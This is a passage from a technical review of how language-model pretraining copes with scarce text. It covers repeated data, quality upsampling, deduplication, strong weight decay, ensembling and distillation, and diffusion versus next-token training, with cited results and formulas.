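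Actual training runs kept improving for longer than these formulas predict. In the table of measured splits on 1 billion tokens, loss was still falling at 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about five times the compute at the predicted minimum. In the main grid, the lowest measured loss at about 500 million unique tokens came from the largest model, with 361 million parameters, after four epochs. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that models beyond the grid's range could improve on this. The minimum at 164 million parameters is therefore better interpreted as a feature of the fitted curve than as the largest useful model size for that much text.

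Loss does turn upward eventually with ordinary weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues followed their own formula's recommendations to higher budgets, with these results:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Recommended model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 350 million parameters, 6 epochs | 23.38 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 700 million, 5 epochs | 22.91 |
| 250 million | 10¹⁹ | 3 billion, 2 epochs | 23.13 |
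| 500 million | 10¹⁹ | 700 million, 5 epochs | 18.48 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.2 billion, 3 epochs | 17.73 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 billion, 2 epochs | 18.16 |

On both corpora, the highest compute budget produced a worse model than the second-highest, so a developer would do better to leave the extra compute unused.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a formula in which the best model size stays finite however much compute is available, because as a model grows, overfitting eventually outweighs the benefit of extra capacity. The remaining compute goes into longer training, and the developer may eventually have to make the model smaller. This conflicts with the advice from Lovelace and colleagues to use larger models and fewer epochs. The runs on 1 billion tokens also count against that advice, at least for training without weight decay, because the larger models got much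 worse when trained for many epochs.

Stronger safeguards against overfitting can move the point at which extra compute stops helping, so that point depends on the training method as well as the text. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay to ten times the usual value and chose new splits to match, perplexity on 250 million tokens fell from 22.93 to 21.66 to 20.34 over the same three budgets. On 500 million tokens with 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, perplexity was 16.63 instead of 18.16. Better methods can also reach a lower loss floor, but these runs used at most about three times the compute at which strong weight decay begins to help, which is too little to show where that floor is.

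## Does it matter which data are repeated?

It matters which data are repeated. A model can benefit from ten or more passes over a scarce source if much of its other training text is new. But repeating a small random sample a hundred times can do more harm than leaving that sample out. The number of times a whole corpus can usefully be repeated therefore doesn't apply directly to real training, where developers repeat some text much more than the rest.

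### Why developers repeat text unevenly

Most developers have a small amount of text that is very good or covers a scarce subject, and far more ordinary web text. Chinchilla's 3.4 passes over Wikipedia were an early example of favouring the first kind. Flat filtering, a simple way to do this, keeps only the best part of the corpus and repeats all of it equally. Quality-based upsampling instead sorts the text into bands by quality and repeats the better bands more often.

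In *Olmo 3*, the report on an openly documented language model, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) compared upsampling with flat filtering by training 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They sorted documents into 20 quality bands. Upsampling did better at every level of repetition they tried, and they used it for the final model.

In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a recipe that repeats data very unevenly. They removed duplicates from a collection of English web pages, leaving 3.7 trillion tokens, and scored each document for quality. For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, their formula took 50% of the training tokens from the best 5% of the text and 49% from the next 15%. If the number of training tokens equals the size of the source, as in their standard set-up, the model trains on the best 5% ten times and on the next 15% about 3.3 times. It never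 trains on the worst 60%. This recipe reached a lower loss than the four others they tried.

### Repeating a small part many times

The first systematic study of partial repetition found surprisingly large damage. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiment, 90% of these were new and the other 10% came from a small random sample repeated many times. An 800-million-parameter model did worst when the sample was 0.1% of the training tokens, repeated 100 times. Its loss was then about as high as that of a model half its size. (The abstract gives 400 million parameters for the equivalent model, and the body of the paper nearly 340 million.)

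Repeating a mid-sized sample a moderate number of times did more harm than repeating a larger sample fewer times or a smaller sample more times. The team suspected that a mid-sized sample is small enough for the model to memorise but large enough to take up much of its capacity. In support of this, the damage peaked at about the point where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero.

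Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training lengths closer to compute-optimal. They again drew 10% of the tokens from a repeated sample, and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. To express the damage in compute, they worked out how much compute a run without repeats would need to reach the same loss. These are the worst cases at 20 tokens per parameter:

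| Model size | Most harmful number of repeats | Size of repeated sample | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | 50,000 tokens | 19% |
| 344 million | about 155 | 4.5 million tokens | 33% |

Leaving out the repeated tokens would have saved only 10% of the compute, so by this measure the repeats did harm as well as wasting compute. The exact percentages are uncertain because the comparison curve is based on six runs, and the loss itself rose by only 1% to 4%.

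The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in proportion to model size:

$$K_{\text{worst}} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$$

For 800 million parameters, the formula gives 66 repeats, fairly close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found. For 7 billion, it gives 8, within the range developers might use on purpose. But the 7-billion figure is a twentyfold extrapolation, and above about 60 billion parameters the formula gives less than one repeat, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues treat it as a trend for very large models, not an exact prediction.

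Both teams repeated random documents and measured the loss on general text, so their results show the harm from repetition but not the benefit a developer hopes to get by repeating especially good documents. Held-out loss may also miss some of the harm. Hernandez and colleagues found that when 3% of the training tokens were repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, a model's overall loss matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller, but its ability to copy a passage matched that of a model three times smaller.

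Moderate repetition of a larger part of the data does much less harm. Chai and Xiong trained models at 20 tokens per parameter and drew half of the training tokens from a subset of web text. Two passes over the subset raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Eight passes raised it by 0.032 for a model with 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion.

They also tested whether it is better to spread the repeats over more text. One set of runs drew 50% of its tokens from a subset seen twice, and another drew a third from a subset seen four times. Both had the same number of unique tokens and the same number of repeated ones. Loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher when the repeats were concentrated in less text, a small difference in the same direction as in the larger experiments.

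### Duplicates that nobody intended

Web text contains many copies of the same passages, so a model can train on some text hundreds of times in what its developer counts as a single epoch. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues removed repeated passages from C4 in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021). This lowered their largest model's perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, even though the model trained on fewer tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues later found that removing duplicates didn't improve scores on their language tasks. The two results are compatible because Lee's team measured perplexity rather than performance on such tasks.

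Standard tools for removing duplicates look for matching strings of words, so they miss translations and paraphrases. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that these near-duplicates become more redundant as models improve. For 1,000 web documents, they compared the parameter changes that each document and its translation would cause in training. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, they were much more alike, so the translation taught the model less that was new.

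Their simplified theory gives the number of documents' worth of independent training signal in n documents that share M distinct meanings:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/M}$$

Here ρ runs from 0, for a model that treats every wording as unrelated, to 1, for a model that responds only to meaning. Suppose 10 million documents share 1 million meanings. They are equivalent to 5 million independent documents for a model with ρ at 0.1, but to only 1.7 million for a better model with ρ at 0.5, so the effective size of the corpus shrinks as the model improves.

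Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues compared samples of up to 100 million documents. As the samples grew, the distance between each document and the one closest to it in meaning shrank steadily, then much faster beyond about 10 million documents.

Their training experiment is weaker evidence for the argument. It used exact copies in place of near-duplicates, which the models they could train were too small to recognise. Limited unique text hardly hurt the smallest models, and the harm grew with model size. But the larger models also trained on more tokens from the same pool, so they repeated it more often. It is still unknown how much real near-duplicates hurt performance.

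### The best filter depends on the compute budget

A strict filter leaves less data, so it has to be repeated sooner. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that this repetition can outweigh the benefit of filtering for models that learn to match images to captions. The study started with 128 million image–caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps the best 10%. When training covered 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, the filtered set beat the unfiltered one by 7.5 percentage points on average over 18 tasks. The unfiltered set was better beyond about 450 million, the point at which a model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times.

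They modelled this by letting the usefulness of a pair halve after a fixed number of repeats. In their fits, the best tenth started out far more useful than the fourth-best tenth but became less useful after four epochs. The best filter for one image-recognition benchmark therefore loosened as training grew longer:

| Pairs processed in training | Best share to keep |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 million | 10% |
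| 100 to 350 million | 20% |
| More than 350 million | 30% |

These models learn by comparing pairs with one another, so a larger set offers disproportionately more comparisons, and the team expects the crossover to come later for larger sets. The exact crossover points therefore don't apply to text, but a simple example shows that the reasoning does.

Suppose a developer has 10 billion tokens of excellent text and unlimited ordinary text. An excellent token is worth two ordinary ones when new, and repeats lose value according to the effective-data formula with R* = 15. The eleventh pass over the excellent text is then worth 1.06 ordinary tokens per token, and the twelfth 0.99. The developer should therefore use only excellent text for the first 11 passes and put any further compute into ordinary text. The values below are in billions of ordinary tokens:

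| Training tokens | Excellent text only | Excellent text once, then ordinary | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 74 | 50 | 74 (4 passes, no ordinary text) |
| 110 billion | 166 | 120 | 166 (11 passes, no ordinary text) |
| 400 billion | 298 | 410 | 456 (11 passes, 290 billion ordinary) |
| 1 trillion | 320 | 1,010 | 1,056 (11 passes, 890 billion ordinary) |

Using only excellent text is the best choice at 40 billion tokens but by far the worst at 1 trillion. If repeated data lost value five times as fast (R* = 3), the developer should switch after three passes.

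Experiments with language models show the same pattern. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, combined a small high-quality set with general web text and varied how strict the quality filter was. A set of documents from roughly the top 5% gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which a set from the top 10% did better. At 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10% set and 2.80 with a set from the top 1%.

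### How often to repeat a scarce source

Sedova and colleagues also derived a formula for mixtures from more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematics, with plentiful general text and measured the loss on the scarce kind. If U is the number of unique tokens in the scarce source and h is its share of the D training tokens, the model makes K = hD/U passes over it. The effective data are

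$$D' = (1-h)\,D + \tau\,U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\right)\right]$$

and the loss for a given model size is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(D')^{\alpha}} + \gamma h$$

The constant τ, which was 2 in the example above, is the value of a new token from the scarce source relative to a general one. The general text never repeats, so its contribution keeps growing after repeating the scarce source stops helping. The last term penalizes giving the scarce source a larger share.

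The best number of passes rose with the length of training, reaching 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual limit of four epochs, but that limit is roughly how long repeats stay almost as good as new text, while 15 to 20 is where the loss on the scarce source is lowest. Even when the whole corpus was repeated, a 127-million-parameter model trained on 1 billion tokens reached its lowest loss at about 15 epochs.

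General text does seem to allow more repetition, though. With 50 million German tokens available, a model with 539 million parameters did best when German made up 1.9% of its training data. At the full training length of about 100 tokens per parameter, that is roughly 20 passes through the German text, although the model had fewer than 0.1 unique German tokens per parameter. In Chai and Xiong's whole-corpus runs, a model with 0.5 unique tokens per parameter did best with fewer than four passes.

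The formula is a rough guide. A developer who used it would waste 26% of the training tokens in the median case, compared with 88% for one who treated repeated tokens as new. The formula's advantage nearly disappears when it is used to predict the loss of a model larger than any it was fitted to. For German text, it explained 65% of the variation, compared with 59% for a formula that ignores repetition.

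Other teams arrived at different numbers:

| Study | Scarce text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Sedova and colleagues | German, 50 million to 1 billion tokens | Up to 15–20, fewer for larger models |
| Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* | Mathematics | About 5, slightly more for larger models |
| Same study | Code, Wikipedia and medical text | Fewer than for mathematics |
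| Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* | 100 million tokens of medical papers | 8 at 520 million parameters |
| Same study | 100 million tokens of court decisions | 12 at 520 million parameters |
| Liu and colleagues | Best 5% of web text | About 10 at 2.5 billion parameters |

As with whole-corpus repetition, the trends with model size differ because the studies held different things fixed. Li and colleagues gave larger models proportionally more text, including more unique text from the scarce source, while Sedova and colleagues and Wang and Kanamori kept the scarce source the same size for all model sizes.

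The gap between 5 passes and 15 to 20 is harder to explain. Sedova and colleagues measured the loss partway through longer runs, as Wang and Kanamori point out. Wang and Kanamori compared finished runs, as did Li and colleagues, and this difference may be one reason for the gap. Chai and Xiong warn that ranking repetition counts by losses measured partway through a run can give the wrong order.

With a fixed source, using a small model's best repetition count for a larger model can greatly increase the larger model's loss. Wang and Kanamori took 80% of the training tokens from the scarce source. When they used the best counts for an 80-million-parameter model to train a 520-million-parameter model, the loss was 0.85 higher than necessary on medical papers and 2.49 higher on court decisions. An increase of 2.49 means the typical probability of the correct token is one-twelfth as high.

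Their alternative is to train models of three small sizes, track how the curve of loss against passes shifts with size, and pick three candidate pass counts for the large model. In both cases, the three candidates included the best of the seven pass counts they tested at 520 million parameters. For developers whose scarce source grows with the model, Li and colleagues suggest the simpler test of training a small model on the same number of tokens per parameter. The small model's best pass count is a cautious estimate for the large model, because the best count rises slightly with size.

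Liu and colleagues model several quality bands at once. In their formula, each band contributes information in proportion to its quality and number of unique tokens, with diminishing returns as the band is repeated. They fitted the formula to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, then used it to predict the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens. The average error was 0.15% and the largest was 0.96%. This is the largest test of these mixture formulas, though it covers only web text sorted by quality.

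### Which text wears out first, and in what order to repeat it

Repetition seems to do more harm with code than with ordinary prose. Chai and Xiong trained a 59-million-parameter model separately on seven kinds of text, each with 200 million unique tokens. The loss improved for at least four epochs on every kind. By 16 epochs, the loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its minimum, while the loss on books hadn't risen. Across the seven sources, the loss worsened faster on text with a more predictable mix of tokens.

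Li and colleagues report what looks like the opposite rule, that text with a lower final loss can usefully be repeated more times. They argue that text with a higher loss contains more unpredictable detail, which the model memorises without learning anything general. They tested only four subjects, so the pattern may not hold for others. The two teams agree about code, which also lost its value after fewer repeats than mathematics in the runs by Li and colleagues.

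The order of the repeats can matter more than the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million to 511 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of web text, divided into blocks called shards. Some models went through the whole corpus before starting again, and others saw each shard several times in a row before moving on. Although the models saw the same tokens the same number of times, repeating each shard consecutively raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the order of the shards within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01 bits per byte.

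Developers should therefore space repeats out. They also can't rely on the gap between training loss and held-out loss to detect the problem, because consecutive replay almost closed that gap while making the model worse.

### Adding other text instead

A developer can avoid some repetition by adding a different kind of text. Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into the training data to replace missing English text, then tested the models on language tasks. Code could fill up to half of the training budget without lowering the scores. The tests didn't include programming, so they may understate the benefit of adding code.

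The team also tested whether strict filtering is worth the lost text. They started with 178 billion tokens, about twice what the run needed, and kept the quarter that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. This improved the results even though the remaining text had to be repeated to complete the run. They recommend filtering only noisy collections, and using both code and repetition when text is scarce.

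Doubling a corpus with code and training on it for four epochs gives eight times as many training tokens as one pass over the original. Four epochs are about as useful as one pass over three times as much new text, so a realistic estimate is that this is equivalent to about six times the original corpus. Even that may be optimistic, because half of the repeated text would be code.

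## Can better training methods get more from the same text?

In small experiments, better training methods have matched the usual method's loss with about a quarter of the text, but they used far more compute. The main options are to penalize large parameter values more strongly during training, average the predictions of several models, or give the model a harder prediction task.

### Stronger weight decay

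Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay setting and g is the change that the training text calls for, a parameter θ becomes

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta g$$

With a learning rate of 0.001, each step shrinks the parameter by 0.01% at the common setting of λ = 0.1 and by 0.32% at λ = 3.2. At the higher setting, a parameter can stay large only if the text keeps pushing it in the same direction. Patterns found in many documents do this more reliably than the peculiarities of a single document.

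Developers often use a weight decay of 0.1 because earlier models did. Kim and colleagues tested whether this value suits a developer with little text and unlimited compute. They used only 200 million tokens of web text, so that they had enough compute to train models far too large for that much text. They kept weight decay at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each model size. The lowest loss they could reach was about 3.75. Making the model ten times larger improved the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

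They then tuned weight decay as well, adjusting the settings until no single change gave a better model. The best values were much higher than usual:

| Model size | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Epochs | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in model size lowered the loss. The largest model had seven parameters for every unique token, which is 140 times the compute-optimal ratio for a single pass.

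Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a slightly different model design. These are their best weight decay settings for each combination of model size and unique tokens:

| Model size | 100 million tokens | 200 million | 300 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
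| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The best weight decay setting rises with model size and falls as the corpus grows. Part of the rise with model size comes from the learning rate, because the smaller models used a higher one and weight decay shrinks parameters in proportion to the product of the two settings. At the best setting in each of the 20 cases, weight decay alone would take 0.5 to 1.7 epochs to shrink a parameter to about 37% of its size. The best setting therefore seems to be roughly the one that makes a model forget, within about one epoch, what the text no longer reinforces. An epoch on a larger corpus has more steps, so each step needs to shrink the parameters less, and developers with trillions of tokens shouldn't simply copy a setting of 3.2.

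### What strong weight decay costs

Strong weight decay makes a model worse if it trains for only one epoch. Lovelace and colleagues compared weight decay settings of 0.1 and 1.0 and found a higher one-epoch loss with 1.0 at every compute budget. For a model with 250 million parameters trained on 5 billion new tokens, their fitted formulas give a loss of 2.85 with 0.1 and 2.99 with 1.0.

In return, repetition harms the model much less. In their penalty formula, the constant for the damage from each extra epoch fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007. Strong weight decay therefore helps only when the model would otherwise overfit badly enough. According to the formula, this starts at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP for 500 million. In training runs near these budgets, the two settings gave almost equal results. At 10¹⁹ FLOP on 500 million tokens, perplexity was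 18.52 with the usual setting and 18.75 with the strong one. At larger budgets, strong weight decay was clearly better.

These crossover points are 130 to 170 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the same text. If the multiple stayed the same for 15 trillion tokens, strong weight decay would start to help at about 10²⁸ FLOP. That estimate is very rough, partly because the team used the same learning rate with both settings. They also tried weight decay values of 0.5 and 3.0 and found that the best value rises as compute grows or text becomes scarcer.

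### Estimating a loss floor

Since the loss now fell steadily with model size, Kim and colleagues could estimate where it would end up with unlimited compute. They fitted a curve to the four tuned models, with N in billions of parameters:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as the model grows, so 3.43 is the estimated loss floor for this method on 200 million tokens. Doubling the model's size roughly halves the distance to the floor, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model is already within 0.04 of it according to the curve.

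The curve has three constants and was fitted to only four data points, so a close fit is not strong evidence that its shape is right. When the team repeated the runs with different random starting points, the estimated floor moved by at most 0.02, which shows that chance differences between runs matter little. The loss could still fall differently for models with more than 1.4 billion parameters.

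### Averaging several models

A developer can lower the floor further by training several models separately and combining their predictions. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that the models gave to each possible next token, then rescaled the result so that the probabilities summed to 1. For M models, the combined probability of a token x is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p_m(x)\right)$$

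The models in such an ensemble trained on the same text, but started from different random parameters and saw the text in a different order. Either difference alone gave most of the benefit. The team points to a theory that when text offers several useful clues to the same answer, a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models may rely on different ones.

For ensembles of M models with 300 million parameters each, the loss approached an estimated floor of 3.34 as M grew, and the gap to that floor shrank roughly in proportion to 1/M. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43, the limit a single model would approach as its size grew without bound.

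Ensemble members worked better together when each trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than was best for a single model, even though this made each one overfit more. Choosing settings for the ensemble lowered the floor from 3.34 to 3.27. For other model sizes, the team used a simple rule of doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay.

Ensembles don't remove the need for large models. According to the fitted curves, no number of 150-million-parameter models would beat the single-model floor. To estimate the benefit of increasing both the size and the number of models, the team estimated the floor for an unlimited number of models at each of four sizes, then fitted a second curve to those estimates and extended it to unlimited model size. This gave a floor of 3.17, which is less certain than the single-model floor because it is extrapolated from other extrapolations.

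### What fivefold data efficiency means

A drop in loss from 3.75 to 3.17 is hard to interpret by itself, so Kim and colleagues converted it into an amount of text. They trained models with the usual weight decay on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, tuning the model size and the number of epochs each time. A curve through the best loss at each token count shows how much text the usual method would need to match a better one. Dividing that amount by 200 million gives the data efficiency.

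| Method on 200 million tokens | Data efficiency | Text needed with the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model, strong weight decay | 2.09 | 418 million |
| Same method, unlimited model size (extrapolated) | 2.29 | 458 million |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models | 3.75 | 750 million |
| Unlimited number and size of models (extrapolated) | 5.17 | 1.03 billion |

The 3.75-fold gain is the best supported of the larger figures, because the team trained and measured that ensemble. (The usual method's best loss is also 3.75, by coincidence.) The usual method already included repetition, so these gains are in addition to those from extra epochs.

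The team predicts that the gain would stay about the same on much larger corpora. They fitted a curve of the form A/U^α + E to each method's results on the four corpora. The methods had similar values of α (0.23 to 0.24) and E (1.89 to 1.96). If both constants are the same for two methods, one is always more data-efficient by the same factor:

$$\text{data efficiency} = \left(\frac{A_{\text{usual}}}{A_{\text{better}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

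On 200 million tokens, taking E as 1.92, the loss exceeds E by 1.83 with the usual method and by 1.25 at the extrapolated floor. The ratio of these two excesses is 1.46, and raising it to the power 1/0.235 gives about 5, in line with the reported figure.

The evidence for larger corpora is weaker. A fivefold gain would make 400 million tokens as useful as 2 billion, more text than the team tested with the usual method. They acknowledge that the fitted curves are noisy. It is therefore unknown whether the gain holds for trillions of tokens.

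The compute is also a serious obstacle. If each of the five models trained for 16 epochs, as the rule for ensembles suggests, together they used about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. Scaling the same method to 15 trillion tokens would require five models with 105 trillion parameters each and about 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer could try smaller ensembles or strong weight decay alone, but would get less of the gain.

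### Moving the gain into one small model

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation, in which one model learns from the output of another, can avoid most of this compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text without a prompt. They then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens.

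| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single 300-million-parameter model | 3.57 |
| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 |
| Single model distilled from the ensemble | 3.36 |

The distilled model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes one-eighth of the compute to run. Its loss was also below 3.43, the estimated limit for single models as they grow larger. The ensemble's extra compute is therefore needed only during training. Developers already train many of their smaller models by distilling larger ones, so this step would fit existing practice. However, they usually distill to get a model that takes less compute to run, rather than to get more from the same text.

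More surprisingly, the method also worked without an ensemble. In self-distillation, a 300-million-parameter model generated text for a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of about 3.43, well below its teacher's. The teacher learned only from the original corpus, so the gain can't come from new facts. Kim and colleagues suggest that the new model in effect combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from a different random start. Mixing in the original text seems to matter, since other researchers have found that training on model-written text can make models worse.

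The models with lower loss also scored higher on simple benchmarks. The team chose its methods by held-out loss and tested the models on three sets of science and common-sense questions only at the end. The best ensemble beat the best model with the usual weight decay by about 9 percentage points on average, and the distilled model beat a 300-million-parameter model with the usual settings by about 7.

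### The mathematics result

Kim and colleagues also tested some of these methods on an existing model. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in MegaMath-Web-Pro. The scores below are averages over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6% |
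| 4 billion, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8% |
| Same, four models averaged | 40.4% |
| Same, eight models averaged | 40.6% |
| All 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2% |

The ensemble of eight did slightly better with 4 billion tokens than a single model did with 73 billion, which the team describes as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

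That number overstates what the methods get from the text. About 4 of the 10 points gained over the published settings came from smaller batches, which means updating the parameters after fewer tokens. The model trained on all 73 billion tokens didn't get this change, so part of the gain comes from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. Most of the ensemble's lead also came from one of the three problem sets. Still, repetition and averaging added 6 points with no new text. Strong weight decay didn't help here, perhaps because the model had already learned from trillions of other tokens.

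### Training a model to fill in hidden words

Masked diffusion language models learn to predict hidden tokens in a passage from all the visible ones, including those that come later. A standard model predicts each token only from the ones before it, which is called next-token or autoregressive training. For each passage, the diffusion training program picks a random share between 0 and 1 and hides about that share of the tokens. To write new text, a masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several rounds.

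Diffusion training could make repetition more useful because the prediction task changes each time the model sees a passage. There are 2^L ways to hide tokens in a passage of L tokens, while next-token training always gives the same L predictions. However, earlier studies of single-epoch training found that diffusion needed up to 16 times as much compute as next-token training to reach the same loss.

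In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token (autoregressive) models on 25 million to 100 million tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best next-token model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and showed no sign of overfitting. It also scored higher on eight of nine benchmarks.

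They fitted the effective-data formula to their runs and got an R* of about 500 for diffusion. Their own next-token runs gave about 31, but they contrast the 500 with the 15 that Muennighoff and colleagues found for next-token training. A hundred epochs are worth about 91 fresh passes when R* is 500, and about 31 fresh passes when R* is 31. But R* compares repeated text with new text for the same kind of model. A diffusion model learns so little from one pass that a second can easily be worth as much as the first, so a high R* doesn't by itself make diffusion the better method.

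The team also estimated how much compute diffusion needs before it overtakes next-token training on U unique tokens:

$$C_{\text{crossover}} \approx 192 \times U^{2.174}$$

For 100 million tokens, this gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16,000 times one compute-optimal pass. For 15 trillion tokens, it gives almost 10³¹ FLOP, though this extrapolates to a corpus 150,000 times larger than any used to fit the formula.

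*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that diffusion can overtake on benchmarks much earlier than the crossover formula predicts. In the largest test, two models with 1.7 billion parameters each were trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code. The diffusion model pulled ahead early in training on one pair of programming benchmarks, and only near the end on another pair. The whole run took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, while the formula gives about 10²⁴ for that much text. The results don't strictly conflict, because the formula concerns loss on web text rather than scores on programming tasks, but the formula is clearly not a general guide.

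In smaller runs by the same team, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters did about as well on 0.5 billion unique tokens as a next-token model did on 1.5 billion. The crossover came later with more or better text and earlier with larger models. Diffusion models eventually overfit when the team trained them for up to 1,000 epochs on small corpora.

This advantage requires a great deal of compute. Ni and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need at least 100 times as much training compute as next-token models to reach their best performance. They also calculate that, if a diffusion model uses as many rounds as there are tokens, running it takes 16 to 4,700 times as many operations per task, depending on the length of the output. Many of these operations can run at the same time, and using fewer rounds would reduce the total. Several companies already offer diffusion models commercially,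 but the advantage Ni and colleagues mention for these products is speed, not better use of scarce text.

### Was the comparison fair to next-token training?

In their main comparisons, both teams trained next-token models with the usual weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for heavy repetition. Ni and colleagues also tried hiding some of the input tokens and, separately, using dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the model to zero during training. Each method helped the next-token models but did not close the gap.

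Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, got a different result. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six benchmarks:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Next-token, usual settings | 46.8% |
| Next-token, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
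| Next-token, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Next-token, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens gave a next-token model almost the same score as a diffusion model, which suggests that diffusion learns well from repeated text because it hides tokens at random. Stronger weight decay or dropout worked even better.

The amount of text may explain why dropout was enough in these runs but not in those by Ni and colleagues. Gao and colleagues had five unique tokens per parameter, while Ni and colleagues had one in their dropout test. Ni and colleagues say that diffusion gains less when the model is smaller or has more text. The way of hiding tokens could also matter. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding inputs didn't help their next-token models at all. Training them to predict the tokens in up to 16 different orders did help, and brought the loss close to that of diffusion.

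Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used 100 million tokens and gave both kinds of model strong weight decay:

| Training method | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Next-token, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Next-token, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |

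Diffusion did better than next-token training at every size with the usual weight decay, but slightly worse at every size with strong weight decay. Most of its earlier advantage evidently came from poor settings for the next-token models.

But these numbers don't show that next-token training is better. A diffusion model's reported loss is an upper bound, so its true loss may be lower, while a next-token model's is exact. A diffusion model with a reported loss of 3.48 could therefore have a true loss below 3.42. The team also tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together for the strongly regularised next-token models, but gave the diffusion models only the new weight decay. For the two larger sizes, the diffusion learning rate was one-fifth as high, which made the same weight decay five times weaker at each step.

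The gap also shrank from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models grew, so diffusion might become the better method at larger sizes. None of these studies compared the two methods on more than 100 million tokens with strong weight decay for both. For now, a developer who is short of text has good reason to try stronger weight decay and dropout first, because they take much less compute than hundreds of epochs of diffusion.

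### When a rising loss doesn't matter

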